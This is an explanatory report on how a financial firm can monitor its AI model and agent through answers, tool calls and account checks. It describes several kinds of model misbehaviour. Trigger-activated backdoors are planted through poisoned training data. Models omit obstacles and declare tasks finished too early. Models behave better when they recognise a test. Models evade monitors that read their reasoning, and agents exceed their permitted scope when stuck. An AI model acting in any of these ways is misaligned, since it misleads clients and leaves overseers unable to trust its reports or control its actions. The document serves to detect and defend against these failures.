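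The firm can do better by having the model judge score every conversation. If the judge is as accurate on leaks as on forbidden recommendations, it will flag nine leaks in ten. But it will also flag about 200 harmless conversations a day, and staff would have to read them all to find the one with a leak. A fixed rule works better for this failure, because software can check whether each account number in an answer belongs to the client who is asking. Better still, the firm can restrict the account-lookup tool to that client's data, and then it doesn't need to estimate the leak rate. Both remedies require somebody to have anticipated the failure.

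### Behaviour tied to a trigger

A model can behave normally except when a request has a particular feature, known as a trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor if somebody planted it, for example by tampering with training data. Comparing score distributions, as in the test by Richter and colleagues, is a poor way to find backdoors because prompts without the trigger get the same answers as before.

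*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply a model's behaviour can depend on one word in the prompt. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers trained a small open-weight model on lists of numbers, some of which came from a model instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words. After training, the small model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned the name Michael and for none of the others.

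Another experiment used a particular system instruction to trigger misaligned answers, meaning answers that suggest harmful aims or values. With the trigger present, the rate of misaligned answers was 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone and 15.7% after training on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. Under an ordinary assistant instruction, the rate was almost the same as the untrained model's. Clarke and colleagues warn that checking or filtering training data in isolation may miss the danger, because the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and harmful in another.

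A fixed test set that never mentioned Michael would give the same results before and after the German training. Sampling live traffic could reveal the change. If 50 of the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations mentioned the name, a month's sample would include about 15 such conversations, and the assistant would answer in German in about 11 of them. A trigger that no client uses by accident would not show up in live traffic either, although it would do no harm until somebody used it.

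The firm can vary the names, dates, languages and account types in its test questions, much as Facchini varied the names of startup founders. It may also help to include instructions that only resemble a likely trigger, because one such instruction drew out some of the misbehaviour that Clarke and colleagues had trained into their model. But no test set can cover every possible request. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, gives as one limitation that misalignment tied to particular contexts may be harder to find, and do more harm, than the company expects.

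These experiments used small models that the researchers had deliberately altered, so they don't show that any commercial model has a backdoor. A firm that fine-tunes its own assistant on data from an outside supplier has more reason to worry than one that uses a large provider's standard model.

### Omissions

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it looks sound. Suppose a client asks how much they paid in fees this year across three accounts. The lookup works for two accounts and fails for the third, and the assistant replies that the fees came to £455, the total for the first two. A reviewer who sees only the conversation has no reason to doubt the figure.

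OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a similar problem in two models released in November 2026. The new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A firm that scored only what the answers said might have recorded the update as an improvement.

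*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early users complained the models declared tasks finished too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of these users had missed last-minute improvements.

Omissions are less of a problem if the firm also monitors tool calls, because failed lookups appear in the log. A fixed rule can flag any answer that follows a failed call without mentioning the failure. If the assistant never tried to look up one of the client's accounts, there is no failed call to find, so the firm also needs a list of what a complete answer must contain. For a question about total fees, the list would include every account the client holds.

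The firm can also create obstacles on purpose. For example, it could remove a necessary document from each of 50 test tasks, run each task ten times and count how often the assistant reports that it is missing. If the reporting rate fell from 95% to 90% between two such rounds, the firm would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the drop. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so a firm that finds this fault may be able to reduce it without waiting for a new model.

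A count of missing warnings doesn't show why the assistant left them out. The assistant may have lost track of the failed lookup, or its training may have rewarded answers that look complete. Richter and colleagues note that deception and hallucination (stating invented facts) can be difficult to score from a prompt and its answer alone. The client is misled either way, but the provider would need to know the reason to correct the training.

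### When a model can tell a test from real use

Testing relies on a model treating a test question like a real one. Rao and colleagues report that researchers have found models detecting when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in real use.

In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model may have recognised when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from the alignment tests. Five months later, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

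The alignment scores that providers publish raise a related doubt. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

This evidence mostly concerns tests for dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show that an assistant explains account fees differently when a question looks like a test. But the possible effect on a monitor is easy to calculate. Suppose the assistant makes a forbidden recommendation in 10% of answers to the firm's risky questions when it doesn't recognise a test, and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 20% of the test questions, the measured rate is

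0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

If the next version recognises 70% of them, the measured rate falls to 4.4%. The firm's results would improve by almost half, but clients asking the same questions would still get a forbidden recommendation 10% of the time.

Live traffic is much less exposed to this problem. The firm scores a live answer after the assistant has written it, so scoring adds nothing to the request that could mark it as a test. Whatever influenced the answer, the score applies to what the client received. A low failure rate on fixed prompts does not prove that the rate is low with clients.

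The firm can check for a gap between live and test behaviour by replaying 1,000 recent investment questions through the same version of the assistant, with the original documents and tool results. If 4.5% of the live answers contained a forbidden recommendation and only 2% of the replayed ones do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The assistant may be recognising the test, but a difference in how the replay software sends the questions could have the same effect, so the staff should rule that out first.

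### Behaviour nobody specified

Suppose the assistant often names funds as examples when it explains how charges work. The firm's own funds make up 20% of the funds it sells but 70% of the examples. Each explanation is accurate, and none tells the client to buy anything. The share was already 70% at approval, but nobody measured it, so every behaviour score stays within tolerance while clients keep hearing mostly about the firm's own products.

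A monitor compares current outputs with the baseline, so it can't detect a fault that was there from the start. If the validators checked fee answers against an outdated schedule, for example, the assistant's wrong answers went into the baseline as correct, and a later correction to the documents would look like drift.

Faults in the monitoring system can last just as long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. At the investment firm, an absence of flags could mean either that the assistant was behaving perfectly or that the classifier had stopped running. Sending a known bad answer through the classifier every day would show whether it was still working.

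To find behaviour that nobody specified, some people need to read conversations without a scoring form. An experienced adviser who reads 20 random conversations a week will read 1,040 a year, which gives a 95% chance of seeing any behaviour that occurs in at least 0.3% of conversations. The adviser still has to recognise it as a problem. The preference for the firm's own funds would be hard to notice this way because no single conversation looks wrong. An analyst could detect it by counting how often the assistant mentions each product and comparing each product's share of mentions with the firm's range.

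Complaints, interviews with clients and records of what clients did next can reveal other unexpected problems. Once someone identifies a problem, the firm can write a score for it and apply that score to its stored conversations, including those from the approval tests, to see whether the behaviour is new or was present from the start.

### Agents: acceptable steps, harmful sequences

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose the firm lets its agent sell investments and arrange withdrawals on a client's instructions. A client asks for £20,000 for building work, so the agent sells part of a fund and schedules the withdrawal. Two days later, the client postpones the work and asks the agent to cancel the withdrawal. The agent cancels it but leaves the £20,000 in cash without telling the client, who believes the money is still invested. The client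 may also owe tax on the sale.

The sale, the payment and the cancellation were all permitted, and the agent carried out each one correctly. A monitor that scored them separately would find no error. The firm also could not approve every sequence in advance, because an agent with ten tools can make a million different sequences of six calls.

Scoring single steps also makes ordinary mistakes look less serious. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, the dashboard would show 99% even though about 18% of tasks would contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent.

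Two models that behave equally well on routine work could differ greatly when they get stuck. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A bank's test set should therefore include some tasks that the agent can't complete, such as a transfer from an account that doesn't exist, and the bank should check what the agent did as well as what it reported. Even if the agent has no failures in 100 cases, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

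The most practical response is to score the whole task. At the end of each day, software can compare the client's latest instructions with the holdings, cash and pending orders in the account. In the example, it would find £20,000 in cash with no withdrawal scheduled and no instruction to hold cash. This is still output monitoring, because the firm can observe the state of the account without seeing inside the model. The check needs records from several days and systems. According to Rao and colleagues, embedding models in larger systems widens what firms must monitor and creates cases that benchmarks do not currently measure.

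A daily check may come too late for an action that nobody can reverse, such as a payment to another bank. For those actions, the firm should require a person's approval before the agent proceeds.

### What reasoning traces and internal measurements could add

A reasoning trace, the text that some models write while working towards an answer, could help with several of these problems. In the fees example, the trace might show that the third lookup had failed, and in a test, it might include a remark that the scenario looks artificial. Reviewers could then see why an answer was incomplete, or why a test result was better than the live one.

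Reasoning traces are an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, and they may be getting less dependable. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that, under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring, and the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* observes that a model can become better behaved in alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor through its reasoning. Monitoring teams have good reason to investigate a worrying trace but can take only modest reassurance from one that shows no problems.

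Internal measurements, such as those of a model's activations, could in principle reveal a trait before it affects any answer, because they don't depend on what the model writes. But only a firm that runs the model itself can take them.

| Evidence | What it could add | Can a bank using a vendor's model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and tool calls | What clients received and what the system did | Yes |
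| Summary of the reasoning | Some steps or doubts that the answer leaves out | From some providers |
| Full reasoning trace | Reasons for an omission; signs of test recognition | Rarely for closed models; yes for an open-weight reasoning model the bank runs itself |
| Activations | Traits that may not show in the text | Only for a model the bank runs itself |
| Provider's internal tests and incident records | Faults that the provider already knows about | Only what the provider or an outside evaluator reports |

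Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than customers do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the evaluators received raw reasoning traces and non-public information by special arrangement. A single bank probably lacks the bargaining power to get the same access.

Banks may be able to rely on such evaluators indirectly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

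A bank that relies on those conclusions can't always check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions freely. Such assessments also concern a developer's models in general, so they don't measure how often a bank's own assistant, with its own instructions and documents, gives clients a wrong answer.

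### The case for relying on outputs

A model's internal activations can harm a client only through its answers and actions, such as a forbidden recommendation the assistant sends or a mistaken payment the agent makes. If an internal reading changed while every answer and action stayed the same, the firm would have a reason to look more closely, but no evidence yet that a client was worse off.

A sound model can also produce bad outputs. During Anthropic's server faults in 2025, some users received damaged answers, but inspecting Claude's weights would have revealed nothing wrong. Output monitoring covers everything that affects the answer, including the provider's servers, the firm's instructions, the documents and the filters.

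Outputs are also the easiest to compare across providers. The firm can send the same 100 questions to three providers' models and compare how often each hands over to a person. It can't compare activations from models with different structures, and reasoning summaries differ in length and detail. If the firm changes provider, its test questions and tolerances still apply, but it would have to redevelop its internal measurements.

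The main objection to monitoring outputs is that it may reveal a problem only after the problem has hurt someone. Measurements inside the model could give an earlier warning, and some harms, such as those from poor pension advice, take years to become visible. The objection is strongest for agents that can move money and much weaker for an assistant that explains fees, where the firm can correct a wrong answer the next day. A bank using a closed model can't get internal measurements, so its practical choice is usually to limit what the agent may do.

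### How far monitoring supports a claim of low risk

A quiet monitor is evidence of low risk only if it would probably have raised an alarm about a real problem. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a serious hidden fault. If *p* is that chance and *d* is the probability that the monitor would have detected the fault by now, then after a period with no alarm the chance becomes

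p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)],

leaving false alarms aside. With a 90% chance of detection, the firm's estimate falls from 10% to about 1%. With the 26% chance that a month's sample has of including the once-in-10,000 leak, it falls only to 7.6%.

Anthropic has made a much larger argument of this kind about its own models. Its August report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, and monitoring is one of the safeguards supporting that claim. Anthropic considers prevention "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears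 only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with the rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples in the report's internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

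METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A bank faces a different and usually much smaller danger, so neither the rating nor the criticism applies to it. But METR's reasoning applies to any firm that treats a lack of alarms as proof of safety. If an assistant has done little harm mainly because it can only explain fees, its clean record is weak evidence of what would happen once the firm lets it move money. Granting that permission would raise the risk even if the model stayed the same.

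The firm can estimate part of *d* by planting known failures among the conversations that its judge and reviewers score. Suppose they find 45 of 50 planted forbidden recommendations but only 15 of 50 planted omissions. Even if they scored every conversation, they would miss most omissions like those, so a month with no detected failures would be much weaker evidence against omissions than against forbidden recommendations.
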